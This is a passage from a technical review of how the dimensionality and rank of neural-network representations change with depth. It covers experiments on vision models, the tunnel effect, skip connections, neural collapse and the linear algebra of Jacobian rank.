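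The high effective ranks at ConvNeXt's last stage may therefore largely reflect the need to carry over the rest of the picture, so they do not show that edits change many directions. The low-rank pictures also do not show that edits change only a few. Reducing the rank of $W$ keeps the strongest directions of the output but removes most of the information about the original image, which would explain the missing background. A few directions are evidently enough for the picture generator to draw a car with a blue body, but that is a different task from moving an existing car's activations to those of its blue copy. The generator may also fill in part of the result, and Krey and colleagues could not separate its contribution from that of the map.

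Two of their other experiments are closer to the question. In one, they added a single learned vector to the activations at every position of every image. This failed for several kinds of edit, probably because many edits depend on what the image already contains. For example, making a photograph grey moves a red car and a green car in different colour directions, and turning on headlights should affect only a few positions. The failure rules out one fixed shift for all images and positions, but the changes could still lie along a single direction and differ in length.

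The other experiment compared real activation changes with the predicted ones at ConvNeXt's last stage. For rotations and conversion to grey, the average cosine similarity was about 0.82 to 0.87, where 1 means the two changes point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. Similarity was much lower for covering part of the image or removing an object. The transformer had a similar pattern, so extra flexibility did not fix the low similarity for these edits. Both models also underestimated the size of large changes.

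For horizontal mirroring, the real and predicted changes were nearly perpendicular, although the resulting pictures looked right. Rearranging the positions alone mirrored the picture without visible loss, so the map may have had little else to learn. This is a reason not to judge an edit to the activations only by the picture it produces.

### Changes weighted by their effect on the output

Bond and colleagues' task-weighted ranks count only the directions in a layer that affect the output. They are effective ranks computed from the squared singular values of the Jacobian of the output with respect to the layer's activations.

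For an output such as a depth map, which gives the distance to every point in the picture, this Jacobian has around ten billion entries. Bond and colleagues avoided storing it. Standard software can compute how the output responds to any one chosen direction $z$, which gives the product $Jz$. If the entries of $z$ are random and equal to 1 or −1, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Jz\rVert^2=\sum_j\sigma_j^2,$$

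so averaging over enough random directions gives the total sensitivity. They used 100 and found an error of roughly 5% or less. Related methods find the 20 most influential directions and estimate the entropy. The table gives the effective ranks they obtained with 50 images.

| Model | Output | Where the activations change | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | Depth map | Layer 2 | 34 |
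| Depth Anything V2, single-layer version | Depth map | Layer 10 | 20 |
| DINOv2 | Final class token | Layer 10 | 270 |
| VGGT | Camera position and angle | Layer 16 | 9 |
| VGGT | Positions of points in space | Input to the final heads | 212 |
| VGGT | Depth map | Input to the final heads | 282 |

VGGT is a transformer that reconstructs a scene in three dimensions from photographs, and its heads are the final parts that compute each kind of output. A large output can have a low rank. The depth map in the first two rows has about 50,000 values but depends mostly on 20 to 34 directions, while the 768 values of DINOv2's class token depend on about 270. The ranks of the two models that estimate depth also differ by a factor of about ten, so the kind of task does not determine the rank.

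These figures don't show how effective rank changes with depth. Only Depth Anything V2 was measured at two layers, and the second measurement used a single-layer version of the set-up, which could explain the fall from 34 to 20. The last two ranks in the table don't describe any single layer, because VGGT's heads take input from four layers at once. For the positions of points, Bond and colleagues separately found that 20 directions at layer 8 accounted for 96.6% of the sensitivity, so the effective rank there can't be much above 30, compared with 212 at the input to the heads.

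The sensitivity may also include directions in which images never move the activations. Bond and colleagues used a network to compress the activations that VGGT's heads read into 4,096 numbers and then reconstruct them. The depth maps remained accurate, but their effective rank fell from 282 to between 30 and 53. A plausible explanation is that the heads react to many artificial changes that real photographs do not cause, and that the compression removed most of these. Both sets of directions matter to someone editing the network, because an edit can move activations in directions that no photograph would.

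A direction can also involve many parts of the image. In Depth Anything V2, the most influential directions were almost equally strong in all tokens, so changing one token could reproduce only a small part of any of them. In DINOv2, a few tokens dominated these directions. Its output could therefore depend on many directions and still be easy to influence through a few tokens.

A test by Bond and colleagues suggests that sensitivity to tiny changes predicts the effect of large ones well in DINOv2 but poorly in a depth-map model. When they merged the 10% of DINOv2's tokens with the lowest predicted sensitivity into other tokens, the final class token changed about fifty times less than when they merged random tokens. When they merged half of the tokens, it changed about 40% less. In the depth-map model, where sensitivity is spread evenly, choosing tokens this way was worse than choosing them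 at random when they merged 20% or fewer, and slightly better when they merged 30% or more.

### What a direct measurement would involve

None of these three studies reports the layer-by-layer effective rank of the activation changes between images and their edited copies. The noise test by Feng and colleagues is the closest, but it uses unnatural changes and counts components instead of computing effective rank. Krey and colleagues compared activations before and after realistic edits, but they analysed the spectrum of the maps they fitted rather than that of the activation changes.

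The basic calculation is simple: at each layer, one computes the spectrum of the differences between edited and original activations. The choice of which differences to group together matters more, because each grouping answers a different question:

- One edit applied to many images shows whether a single direction could produce or undo that edit everywhere.
- Many edits applied to one image show how many directions the layer uses around that image.
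- All edits and images together show how many directions an editor would need in total.

For the first grouping, the calculation should also be run without subtracting the average change. The second grouping needs far more edits than existing studies provide; Krey and colleagues, for example, used 17 for cars. By Amin's small-sample formula, with 17 edits a true participation ratio of 50 would appear as 12, and a true ratio of 10 would appear as 6. Randomly varying hue, brightness, position and size together would supply hundreds of edits per image.

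The same images and edits would have to be used for every layer, with each edit applied at several strengths, because the effects of weak edits should match the Jacobian's predictions and those of strong edits may not. Differences between unrelated photographs would provide a baseline for each layer, since a count of 40 means something different in a layer that uses 50 directions across images than in one that uses 500. It would also help to compute the counts with and without averaging over positions, and in an untrained copy of the network. Multiplying each difference by the output Jacobian from Bond and colleagues' method would show, for small edits, how many of the directions changed by an edit also affect the network's answer.

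## Training experiments that change the depth profile

Existing trained networks differ in architecture, data and training all at once, so comparing them rarely shows what shapes a depth profile. It is more direct to train networks that differ in one factor and measure how the dimensionality of each layer's representation changes. Researchers have varied image brightness, labels, network size, the number of classes, skip connections and the similarity between channels. Many of these experiments used small images and ten classes, so their results may not carry over to networks trained on ImageNet.

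### Added brightness and shuffled labels

Ansuini and colleagues proposed that dimensionality rises in the early layers because these layers remove differences in brightness and contrast. They tested this explanation on MNIST with a small network of two convolutional and two fully connected layers. When they trained the network on ordinary digits, there was no early rise.

They then made each image brighter by a random amount, the same for all of its pixels:

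$$x_i^\star = x_i + \lambda\,\xi_i .$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of pixel values of image $i$, $\xi_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is 100. This change stretches the cloud of images along one direction, and the estimated intrinsic dimension of the input fell from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on the brightened digits still reached about 98% accuracy, and the intrinsic dimension of its representations now rose and then fell with depth.

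A convolutional layer can easily remove this kind of brightness. If a filter's nine weights sum to zero, adding the same amount to every pixel leaves its output unchanged. The remaining differences between digits then determine which images are neighbours, and the estimate rises again.

The added brightness gives the images one more independent way to vary, so it lowered the estimate without lowering their true dimension. The early rise in this network is therefore best understood as variance becoming more even, which agrees with Schulte and Rügamer's account.

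The experiment shows that strong, irrelevant variation in the input is enough to produce an early rise, but the rise in ImageNet networks may have a different cause, since brightness in photographs varies less drastically and differs from one part of a picture to another. Running the brightened digits through an untrained network would help show how much of the rise depends on learning.

To test the late fall in intrinsic dimension, Ansuini and colleagues trained a network on the ordinary digits with randomly shuffled labels. The network memorised every training label. The intrinsic dimension of its representations grew considerably over the second half of the layers and came close to ten at the output, the maximum for ten output units. With the correct labels, it had fallen towards the output.

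The images, the architecture and the number of classes were the same in both cases, so having only ten classes is not enough to produce the late fall. The labels also have to match something in the images. However, memorising requires the network to separate digits that look almost identical, which may take extra dimensions. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the one Ansuini and colleagues prefer, that the fall reflects learning that generalises to new images.

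### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) provide much more evidence about late narrowing in *The Tunnel Effect*. They trained fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets on small photographs and attached a linear probe to each layer. A linear probe is a classifier that computes class scores as weighted sums of one layer's activations. They kept the network fixed while training the probes, so each probe's accuracy shows how well flat boundaries can separate the classes at that layer.

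In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the probe at layer 7 reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. Masarczyk and colleagues call the layers up to this point the extractor and the remaining layers the tunnel. They measured each layer's numerical rank by counting the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix that were more than a thousandth of the largest one. The rank fell through the tunnel to about the number of classes. Representations of images from the same class moved closer together while the class averages moved apart, which resembles neural collapse.

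The threshold can exaggerate this fall because it scales with the largest eigenvalue. Suppose the averages of ten classes differ along nine directions with a variance of 1 each, and images within a class vary along 200 other directions with a variance of 0.01 each. All 209 directions exceed the threshold of 0.001. If the variance between classes grows to 20 per direction and the variance within classes stays the same, the threshold rises to 0.02 and the numerical rank drops from 209 to 9, while the participation ratio falls only from 13.4 to 9.2. In VGG-19 the variation within classes also shrank, so the representation did narrow, but the fall in numerical rank doesn't measure by how much.

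ResNet-34 fits the pattern less well. When it was trained on CIFAR-10, probes reached 95% of the final accuracy only at layer 20 of 34. Its representations had a higher rank than those of the VGGs, and the rank jumped at layer 29, the end of the second-to-last stage.

In VGG-19, the rank of the deeper layers fell to near the number of classes within the first 75 training steps and stayed there, while the rank of earlier layers tended to rise over the rest of training. The weights of the deeper layers changed much less than those of the earlier layers, but resetting the deeper layers to their initial weights made the network considerably less accurate. Ansuini and colleagues saw a similar split in intrinsic dimension when they trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, although the dimension of the last hidden layer slowly rose again after an initial drop.

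### Depth, width and number of classes

Extra layers mostly lengthen the tunnel. Masarczyk and colleagues found that the tunnel always began at the fourth layer in fully connected networks of various depths up to 12 layers, and at layer 7 in both VGG-16 and VGG-19. They also trained shorter versions of VGG-19 from scratch, which were about as accurate as the original unless they had fewer layers than its extractor. The share of a network's depth taken up by the late narrowing therefore depends partly on how many more layers the network has than its task requires.

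Masarczyk and colleagues conclude that wider networks have longer tunnels too, but the evidence is weak. Cutting the width of VGG-19 to a quarter moved the start of the tunnel from layer 7 to layer 8, and doubling the width left it at layer 7. Two of their own results for VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-100 differ by just as much, with the tunnel starting at layer 8 in one and layer 9 in the other. In ResNet-34, the tunnel began at layer 20 at the normal width and at layer 24 at both a quarter and double that width.

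To test the effect of the number of classes, they trained networks on 30%, 50% or all of the classes in three datasets. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes. CINIC-10 has ten classes, like CIFAR-10, but several times as many images. The table shows the layer where the tunnel began.

| Network | Dataset | 30% of classes | 50% of classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
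| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 19 | 19 | 21 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 9 | 9 | 17 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 30 | 30 | 31 |

The tunnel generally starts earlier when a network is trained on fewer classes, but within a dataset the difference is mostly only one or two layers. The largest differences are between datasets. In ResNet-34, the tunnel starts at layer 21 with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and at layer 30 with 30 classes from CIFAR-100. Using all 100 classes delays it by one more layer. Most of the effect may occur between ten and 30 classes, or how fine the categories are may matter more than how many there are. Removing classes also removes their images, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of having fewer classes from that of having less training data.

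Another of their experiments is better evidence that the number of classes matters. They trained a VGG-19 on five classes of CIFAR-10, then on the other five, and saved a copy after each task. Replacing the first copy's tunnel with the second copy's hardly changed its accuracy on the first task, which went from 92.0% to 92.5%. But when the first task had seven classes and the second had three, the tunnel from the three-class task performed poorly on the seven-class task. The tunnel seems to keep roughly as many directions as there are classes, whichever classes they are.

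### Transfer to other images

A network that has lost directions in its late layers may be less useful for recognising new categories. Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and trained linear probes on their layers to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100. Probe accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel, then fell through the tunnel roughly in step with the rank. In ResNet-34, accuracy and rank both jumped at layer 29. The decline in accuracy was smallest for STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so the tunnel appears to remove mainly distinctions that the training classes don't need.

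Later work found that this loss is far from universal. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 networks from the VGG, ResNet and vision transformer families, most of them on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. For each of eight other datasets, they divided the probe accuracy at the last hidden layer by the accuracy at the best layer, so a score of 100% means that the late layers lose nothing. When each network's scores were averaged over the eight datasets, 39 networks scored below 80%, which counts as a strong tunnel, and four scored at least 95%.

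Harun and colleagues also tested the effects of the number of classes and the number of images separately. With the training set fixed at 10,000 images, the tunnel effect in an 11-layer VGG became much weaker as the number of classes increased from 10 to 50 to 100. With 100 classes, raising the number of images per class from 100 to 700 made relatively little difference.

Several other changes had a considerable effect on the average score:

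| Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Random cropping and mirroring of the training images | 64% | 78% |
| 17 layers in a VGG instead of 11 | 89% | 69% |
| No pooling in the first two stages of a VGG, small images | 65% | 84% |

Using images larger than 32 by 32 pixels also helped, but by this score the effect was small at 224 by 224 and negligible at 64 by 64. The effect of pooling suggests why image size could matter. Five pooling layers shrink a 32-pixel image to a single position but leave a 224-pixel image with a seven-by-seven grid. Without the first two pooling steps, the 32-pixel image keeps a four-by-four grid. Some of the narrowing in networks trained on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from using designs meant for larger images.

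Harun and colleagues also examined eight standard networks pretrained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50s each had a weak one. This fits the measurements in which the participation ratio of ImageNet networks keeps rising until late in the network. But Harun and colleagues measured transfer to new categories instead of rank, and a layer could lose many directions without losing any that help with those categories.

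Their results also show that where a tunnel starts depends on how the tunnel is defined. In one 17-layer VGG, probe accuracy on the training classes reached 95% of its final value at layer 14, while accuracy on other datasets had been falling since layer 9.

They also repeated the tunnel swap with a ResNet-18 and two groups of 50 ImageNet classes. This time, accuracy on the first task fell from 64% to 38% with small images and from 74% to 54% with large ones. The late layers had learned something specific to their classes, so the interchangeable tunnels in the CIFAR-10 experiment are probably not typical of networks trained on richer tasks.

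Training settings can affect how strongly representations narrow, even when the data and classes stay the same. *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) examines the effect of temperature, a number that divides the class scores before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Networks that started training with smaller scores ended up with scores of lower numerical rank and transferred less well, even when their final accuracy was comparable. This rank describes only the output scores, so it doesn't give a full depth profile.

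### Removing skip connections

*Representations Have Trajectories* tests the effect of skip connections by comparing 24 small vision transformers that have them with 24 that do not. The two groups have the same combinations of depth, width, activation function and optimizer, and all of the models were trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives averages over the eight nine-block models in each group. Effective rank here is computed from the singular values of the activations.

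| Layer | Effective rank, no skips | Effective rank, skips | Stable rank, no skips | Stable rank, skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 39.7 | 57.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Block 3 | 21.6 | 73.3 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| Block 5 | 12.4 | 76.6 | 2.7 | 8.3 |
| Block 7 | 11.3 | 76.9 | 2.7 | 8.5 |
| Block 9 | 13.5 | 75.1 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| Last hidden layer | 13.4 | 59.2 | 2.6 | 5.8 |

In the models without skip connections, effective rank falls by more than two thirds over the first five blocks and then stays low. Adding skip connections makes it rise instead and then stay nearly level until the last hidden layer, even though the models have only ten classes to learn. Stable rank falls much less than effective rank in the models without skip connections, from 3.5 to 2.5. Because stable rank is less sensitive to weak directions, the directions that disappear with depth are probably mostly weak.

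Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 27.1 at the first block and 11.9 at block 7. The averages include the two runs that never learned the task, whose representations shrank to about one dimension. If those two had an effective rank of about 1 at block 7, the other six averaged about 15. That is still a fifth of the value with skip connections, so the failed runs do not explain the difference.

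A more serious problem is that the models without skip connections also learned less. With nine blocks, they averaged 49% test accuracy, compared with 77% for those with them. Low rank could be a cause of poor learning, a result of it, or both. The three-block models allow a fairer comparison because none failed and their accuracies were closer, at 68% and 76%. At the last block, their effective ranks were 29.7 without skip connections and 72.7 with them. Skip connections therefore seem to preserve many directions even when both kinds of model learn reasonably well.

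The most extreme narrowing may not come from learning. The same paper describes thousands of small fully connected networks trained on artificial data. In the main set of runs, every network whose representation ended up one-dimensional was already one-dimensional after one training step. This suggests that the architecture and starting weights caused the narrowing, at least in those networks.

Skip connections appear to matter less in convolutional networks. The six ResNets in *Representations Have Trajectories* all ended with similar effective ranks, although two had no skip connections. This is limited evidence, with only one run per design. Masarczyk and colleagues also found only moderate changes when they trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 without skip connections. The tunnels began about two layers earlier, the jump in rank at layer 29 of ResNet-34 disappeared, and transfer got worse.

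Batch normalization may explain the difference. ResNets use it to rescale each channel according to its mean and variance over a group of images. *Representations Have Trajectories* cites a proof that batch normalization prevents the loss of rank in deep networks with random weights. If it does the same in trained ResNets, it would still protect against rank loss without the skip connections. The small transformers normalize each token separately, which doesn't keep the representations of different images distinct.

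### Making neighbouring channels similar

All of the rank measurements in the training experiments so far come from networks trained on small images with at most 100 classes. The TopoNets of Deb and colleagues avoid this limitation, because they are ResNets trained on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The penalty that makes neighbouring channels similar acts on the weights. For each convolutional layer in the residual blocks, Deb and colleagues blurred the imaginary sheet of channels and rewarded the network when the original weights resembled the blurred ones:

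$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{training}} - \frac{\tau}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(C_i, C_i').$$

Here $C_i$ is one map of weights across the sheet, $C_i'$ is its blurred version, $N$ is the number of maps, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The experiments included ResNet-18s trained with six strengths between 0.5 and 50, ResNet-50s trained with strengths of 1 and 30, and ordinary versions of both.

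A lower participation ratio is almost a mathematical consequence of this penalty, since channels with similar weights respond to similar things. If $n$ channels have equal variance and every pair has a correlation of $\rho$, their participation ratio is

$$\text{PR} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho^2}.$$

Nine uncorrelated channels have a ratio of 9, but the ratio falls to 3 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5. If a layer consisted of such correlated groups of nine, with no correlation between groups, its dimension would fall to a third even though every channel remained as active as before.

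Earlier topographic networks had fewer dimensions but were also less accurate, so the loss of dimensions could have been a side effect of poor learning. In the TopoNets, the participation ratio was significantly more closely related to the similarity between channels than to accuracy, with which it had no significant correlation. With only about ten networks, a modest relation to accuracy could have gone undetected, especially since the strongest penalty reduced ResNet-18's accuracy considerably. Still, similarity between channels is the better explanation for the lower dimension in these networks.

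Deb and colleagues' result doesn't explain why the dimension of representations rises or falls with depth in ordinary networks. They applied the penalty throughout the residual blocks and related the resulting dimension to the similarity and accuracy of the whole network. Connecting their result to the depth profile would require measuring how similar the channels of an ordinary ResNet are at each layer, and then applying the penalty only to early or only to late layers.

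## Mathematical explanations of widening and narrowing

Linear algebra limits what a layer can do, whatever the network has learned. The strictest limit applies to the rank of the Jacobian.

### Why the Jacobian cannot gain rank

Let $B$ be the Jacobian from the image to one layer, and $A$ the Jacobian from that layer to the next. By the chain rule, the Jacobian from the image to the next layer is the product $AB$. A small pixel change $\varepsilon$ moves the first layer by $B\varepsilon$, and all such movements together fill a space with $\operatorname{rank}(B)$ dimensions. $A$ turns each basis vector of that space into one new vector, and every movement of the next layer is a combination of these new vectors. There are no more of them than before, so the rank of $AB$ is at most the rank of $B$. Every output of $AB$ is also an output of $A$, so the rank of $AB$ is at most the rank of $A$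 too:

$$\operatorname{rank}(AB)\le\min\{\operatorname{rank}(A),\operatorname{rank}(B)\}.$$

The same argument applies at every layer, so the rank cannot increase with depth. If one layer has 64 units, no later layer can respond to tiny changes in more than 64 independent directions, however wide it is.

Feng and colleagues show that when one linear map follows another, the rank falls by the number of independent directions that the first map produces and the second sends to zero. In the three-neuron layer, changing the brightness moved the activations of neurons A, B and C by (2, 1, −1), and changing the hue moved them by (0, 1, 1). Suppose the next layer has two units that compute A − B + C and A + 2C. Changing the brightness affects neither unit, and changing the hue affects only the second, so the rank falls from two to one.

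This argument doesn't determine how fast the rank falls, but Feng and colleagues derive a rate for layers of $n$ units whose Jacobians are independent random Gaussian matrices. When $n$ is large, each layer multiplies the ratio of the $k$-th singular value to the largest by roughly $\sqrt{1-k/n}$. With 1,000 units, the ratio for the 500th singular value shrinks by a factor of about 0.71 per layer. After 50 layers it is about $3\times10^{-8}$, too small to count towards the numerical rank. This explains the exponential fall in their untrained 50-layer network, but training can make the layers depend on one another, and then the formula no longer applies.

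### How linear dimension can rise anyway

Early widening is consistent with this limit because the linear measures weight directions by their variance, whereas rank counts every direction equally. Suppose a layer's activations vary along two perpendicular directions with variances of 4 and 1. The shares of the variance are 0.8 and 0.2, so the effective rank is 1.65. If the next layer halves the activations along the first direction, both variances become 1 and the effective rank rises to 2, while the true rank stays at 2.

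Rescaling cannot raise the effective rank above the true rank of the covariance, but a nonlinear layer can, by folding the activations. Suppose a number $t$ varies evenly between −1 and 1, and two ReLU neurons compute $\max(t,0)$ and $\max(-t,0)$. The layer folds a straight line of points into an L-shape, which spans two linear directions. The variances along these directions are 1/6 and 1/24, again in the ratio 4 to 1, so the effective rank rises from 1 to 1.65. A later layer could rescale them and raise it to 2. Except at the corner, a small change in $t$ still moves the activations along only one direction.

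The product rule limits only the number of independent directions in which a layer's response can change when one image changes slightly, so it doesn't prevent a linear dimension from rising at any depth.

### Discarding irrelevant variation step by step

A classifier doesn't need to distinguish two images that differ only in ways irrelevant to their class. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) uses the Random Hierarchy Model, a recipe for generating artificial classification tasks, to examine how a network might discard such differences. Each class in the model can appear as any of $m$ groups of high-level features, much as a picture of a dog can combine different faces, bodies and backgrounds. Each high-level feature can appear as any of $m$ groups of lower-level features, and so on for $L$ levels. Groups that stand for the same feature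 are called synonyms.

Suppose there are three levels, two features in each group and three synonyms for each feature. An input consists of eight low-level features. Generating it takes one choice of synonym at the top level, two at the middle and four at the bottom, so each class has $3^7 = 2{,}187$ versions. A layer that recognises the bottom synonyms can replace the eight features with four, which leaves 27 versions. A second such layer leaves three versions, and a third leaves only the class.

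To see whether trained networks work this way, Cagnetta and colleagues exchanged synonyms in an input and measured how far the activations moved:

$$S=\frac{\text{average squared change after exchanging synonyms}}{\text{average squared distance between unrelated inputs}}.$$

The experiment directly measured the size of activation changes, but not their dimension. In a four-layer convolutional network, exchanging the lowest-level synonyms had almost no effect on activations from the second layer onwards. For each higher level of synonyms, the effect lasted one layer longer. The network learned to ignore exchanges at all levels at about the same training set size, roughly the number of classes times $m^L$, where $m$ is the number of synonyms and $L$ is the number of levels. With eight classes, eight synonyms and three levels, that is 4,096 examples.

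A network can recognise synonyms because, within any class, they occur as often as each other. When Cagnetta and colleagues removed the link between low-level features and classes, deep networks did little better than chance on new inputs, even when trained on over 90% of all possible data. This may help explain why intrinsic dimension rose towards the output in the MNIST experiment with shuffled labels, since random labels give the network no evidence about which differences it can ignore.

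Cagnetta and colleagues also estimated the dimension of each layer in one trained network. They measured how quickly the distance between nearest neighbours shrank as they added points, since this distance is proportional to $P^{-1/d}$ for $P$ points in $d$ dimensions. The estimate fell steadily with depth and did not rise near the input.

They warn that early rises in estimated dimension in other networks can be spurious. A layer can even out a stretched direction, as with the long, thin strip described earlier, and so raise the estimate without adding a dimension. They attribute the steady fall in their own network to the absence of stretched directions in their artificial data.

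This account could be made to fit any early rise in dimensionality unless someone identifies the stretched direction beforehand, as Ansuini and colleagues did with the brightened MNIST digits. Real images also lack the model's clean hierarchy, in which every feature has the same number of synonyms and no group of features is ambiguous.

### Neural collapse and the number of classes

Neural collapse gives a more specific prediction for the last hidden layer. Late in training, the activations for each class gather around their average, and these class averages become equally spaced. The remaining dimension then depends on the number of classes, $K$.

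If the classes are equally common, the $K$ class averages add up to zero once we subtract the overall mean. Any $K-1$ of them therefore determine the last one, so they span at most $K-1$ dimensions. Three equally spaced averages form a triangle in a plane, and four form a tetrahedron in three dimensions. If equally spaced averages have length 1, the inner product of each pair is $-1/(K-1)$. The matrix of inner products then has $K-1$ eigenvalues equal to $K/(K-1)$ and one equal to zero. The variance is the same in all $K-1$ directions, so the effective rank and the participation ratio are both exactly $K-1$.

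When a network collapses completely, the variation within each class disappears, and the participation ratio of the last hidden layer is one less than the number of classes if the layer is wide enough. Suppose a middle layer has a participation ratio of 60 in both a CIFAR-10 network, which has ten classes, and an ImageNet network, which has a thousand. If both networks collapse completely, the ratio falls to 9 in the CIFAR-10 network and can rise to 999 in the ImageNet network. ResNet-50 is wide enough to reach 999 because its last hidden layer has 2,048 units, but ResNet-18 has only 512.

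The ratio can be far below this ceiling because ImageNet's classes are not equally different. Many are breeds of dog, for example. Suppose the thousand classes form ten equal groups, and differences between groups account for 90% of the variance, spread evenly over nine directions. The other 10% is spread evenly over the remaining 990 directions. The class averages still span 999 dimensions, but their participation ratio is only about 11 and their effective rank about 20. Linear dimension therefore can rise late in an ImageNet network, but it doesn't have to.

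The proofs also rely on demanding assumptions, usually that every class has the same number of training images, that training can move the last-layer activations freely, and that training penalizes large weights (weight decay) or imposes a similar restriction. The collapse becomes strong only if training continues long after the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, and training on ImageNet often stops earlier. New images also may not cluster as tightly as the training images.

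### Evidence from intermediate layers

A theory of only the last hidden layer can't explain why narrowing often begins much earlier, as in the tunnel effect. Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, looked for related patterns inside ResNets. They measured the Jacobian of each residual block, excluding the skip connection, in networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and other small datasets.

In fully connected ResNets, each correction responded mainly along about as many directions as there were classes, or fewer. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the ten largest singular values were clearly larger than the next ten. The strongest directions were nearly the same from block to block, so each block amplified what the previous one had amplified. This alignment was absent before training, so Feng and colleagues' assumption that layers are independent fails in these trained ResNets.

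Li and Papyan also found that the largest singular value was close to $1/i$ in the $i$-th block after the alignment began. If the $i$-th block stretches a direction by a factor of $1+1/i$, the total stretch after $n$ blocks is $n+1$, so each block moves the activations by the same amount. This matches their observation that an image's representations are roughly evenly spaced along a line.

Such growth can cause strong narrowing without any loss of rank. Suppose 512 directions start with equal variance, and eleven blocks stretch ten of them at this rate and leave the rest unchanged. The variance in those ten directions grows by a factor of $12^2=144$, and the participation ratio falls from 512 to about 18, while the rank remains 512.

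These results came from networks trained in an unusual way, with 500 passes through the data and strong weight decay. The fully connected network reached only 58% accuracy on CIFAR-10, though the convolutional ones reached about 88%. Li and Papyan claim the limit on rank only for the fully connected networks. All their measurements use training images. Their proof covers two classes and Jacobians that can take any values. It shows only that an aligned solution is among the best, not that training will find it.

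### Pressure towards even fewer dimensions

Neural collapse may not be optimal in a deep network, because weight decay can favour solutions with fewer than $K-1$ dimensions. This preference is one form of low-rank bias.

Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019) gave an early example of low-rank activations in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*. They trained a four-layer convolutional network to separate two CIFAR-10 classes. Its last hidden layer had 84 units, but the activations had rank 2 when training used gradient descent with momentum. With the Adam optimizer or batch normalization, almost all the variance lay in the first 20 components. They also proved that if the last hidden layer is linear and its weights start at zero, gradient descent keeps its activations on a single line, because every update to those weights points along the classifier's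 one weight vector.

Two classes can't settle which account is right, because neural collapse also predicts a single direction when $K=2$. The accounts differ for more classes. Consider a network with $L$ weight matrices and no nonlinear steps, where the product of the matrices has singular values $s_i$. Weight decay penalises the sum of all the squared weights. The cheapest way to produce a strength of $s_i$ is to share it equally among the matrices, which costs $s_i^{2/L}$ in each. The total is

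$$L\sum_i s_i^{2/L}.$$

As $L$ grows, the exponent approaches zero, and each direction adds nearly the same penalty whatever its strength. A deep network can then reduce the total penalty by using fewer, stronger directions.

For example, ten class averages could all be the same distance from each other in nine dimensions, or they could lie around a circle in two. If the correct class must score at least 1 higher than any other, the nine-dimensional arrangement needs nine singular values of 1. The circle needs two singular values of about 26.2 each, because neighbouring classes are close together. The table gives the cost divided by $L$.

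| Number of weight matrices | Nine dimensions | Two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 52.4 |
| 4 | 9 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 9 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 9 | 3.8 |

With five or more matrices, the circle has a smaller weight penalty, so full neural collapse isn't always the best solution under weight decay. ReLUs change the exact penalties, and training from random weights may never find the solution with the smallest penalty. In the VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the numerical rank fell to about the number of classes rather than to two, which is evidence for neural collapse in that network. The question is open for ImageNet networks, because a participation ratio far below 999 could come from low-rank bias, similar classes or incomplete collapse.

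### How skip connections preserve rank

A skip connection changes a block's Jacobian from $J$ to $I+J$. If $J$ shortens every non-zero vector, $I+J$ has full rank. Otherwise, some non-zero vector $v$ would satisfy $(I+J)v=0$, so $Jv=-v$, which has the same length as $v$. Feng and colleagues use this argument to explain why residual networks resist rank loss. It applies only to blocks whose skip connection passes the activations through unchanged, which excludes a few blocks between stages in ResNets.

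Full rank still allows some directions to become much weaker than others. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, therefore studies the effective rank of the Jacobian, computed from its singular values. The paper concerns networks of feedforward blocks with random starting weights. Such a block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear step and multiplies by a second matrix. If $\beta$ sets the strength of each block's correction, the Jacobian through $L$ blocks is

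$$(I+\beta J_L)\cdots(I+\beta J_1)=I+\beta\sum_i J_i+\beta^2\sum_{i<j}J_jJ_i+\cdots$$

The first term passes only through skip connections and has full rank. Later terms pass through more blocks and lose more effective rank. If the corrections are strong, the terms that pass through many blocks dominate and the effective rank collapses. Weak corrections preserve the effective rank, but the network then behaves more like a collection of shallow networks than a deep one whose layers build on one another.

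At the start of training, the corrections point in nearly random directions, so the size of their sum grows like a random walk, in proportion to $\sqrt L$, where $L$ is the number of blocks. Everett found that if the scale of the starting weights is fixed, the effective rank depends almost entirely on $\beta\sqrt L$, where $\beta$ is the correction strength. A network with four times as many blocks therefore keeps the same effective rank if its corrections are half as strong.

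### Where normalization goes

Normalization affects rank by changing the size of each block's correction relative to the activations on the skip connection. Many modern transformers normalize the input to each block but not the skip connection. The activations on the skip connection then grow roughly with the square root of depth, while each correction stays about the same size. Later blocks therefore make relatively smaller changes, and the effective rank levels off. The original transformer instead normalized the sum after each block. This resets the activations to the same size every time, so each block makes an equally strong correction and the rank keeps falling.

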